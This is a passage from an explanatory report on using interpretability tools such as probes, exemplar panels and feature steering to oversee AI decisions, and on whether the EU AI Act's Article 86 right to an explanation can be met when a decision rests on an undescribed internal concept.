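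The overseer has to try suitable prompts and notice what changes, so an effect on one rare kind of decision is easy to miss. A large α can also push the model into a state it never reaches on its own, where odd output may reveal little about the feature. Pushing equally hard along random directions would show whether the effect is specific to the feature.

A direction that detects a problem well may be useless for fixing it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Changing the models' activity did not correct these errors in any of the seven models tested. The probes may have found a sign of the error instead of its cause, or the models may not have known the right answer, which changing the strength of one direction was unlikely to supply. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's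 confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes did. The probes' main advantage was that they could flag a likely error before the model wrote anything.

| Option | Need for labels | Human time | Reasons it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Correct positive and negative examples | Mostly spent on labelling | A score, but no reason |
| Exemplar panel | None if the network's activations select the examples | A minute or more per feature, and more for each new case | "It resembles these" |
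| Reviewer trained by feedback | A correct answer for every practice item | Perhaps an hour or more per concept, plus refreshers | Partial, and possibly mistaken |
| Changing a feature's strength | None | Choosing prompts and comparing outputs | What the feature does, but not what activates it |

An overseer could combine these options. They could change a feature's strength to see whether it deserves attention, use a panel to teach a few people to recognise it, and then train a probe on those people's labels to look for the same concept in another model.

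### What is harder without words

A person can challenge a stated reason. If a bank says it refused a loan because of missed payments, the applicant can show that there were none. If the bank says only that the application resembles others it has refused, the applicant can point to differences, but neither side can tell whether they matter.

Descriptions are also easier to pass on than probes or trained reviewers. A probe works only with the model whose activity it learned from, and a reviewer who leaves takes their skill with them. A new team can reuse the labelled examples, as can developers working with a new model, but someone has to repeat the training. A company could write a rule based on a probe's score, such as "stop any action that scores above 0.9". The developers could apply it, but people subject to it would not know how to comply.

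An overseer can still check such a concept for bias. If a probe flags 12% of women and 6% of men, the overseer can see the difference without knowing what the probe detects. But the overseer can't tell from those rates whether the concept is a stand-in for sex or a relevant property that is more common among women. Looking at examples may not help either. Before researchers described the differences, ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's, so they would not have noticed that a feature was tracking a patient's sex.

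### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk AI systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

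The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit. It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. The research programme AlgoSoc adds that the right matters only where the person has no right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 86 unchanged. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with no later date for the chapter that contains Article 86. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 therefore seems to be formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the classification rules apply. Systems already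 on the market by 2 December 2027 come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an account of every feature inside a model. Suppose a bank refuses a loan largely because of an internal concept that nobody can describe. The bank could still explain that an employee relied on the system's score, and that the applicant's income and debts affected the score. It could also find by experiment that the system would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €5,000 less. This would tell the applicant what to change, but not whether the concept was a fair basis for the decision. The bank could also show the applicant similar cases, but that would reveal other customers' private information.

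It is not settled whether such an explanation would be enough. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, notes that Article 86 does not detail how companies must comply. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the bank's answer would be inadequate if the undescribed concept had decided the case, because the applicant could not argue that the concept was irrelevant or unfair.
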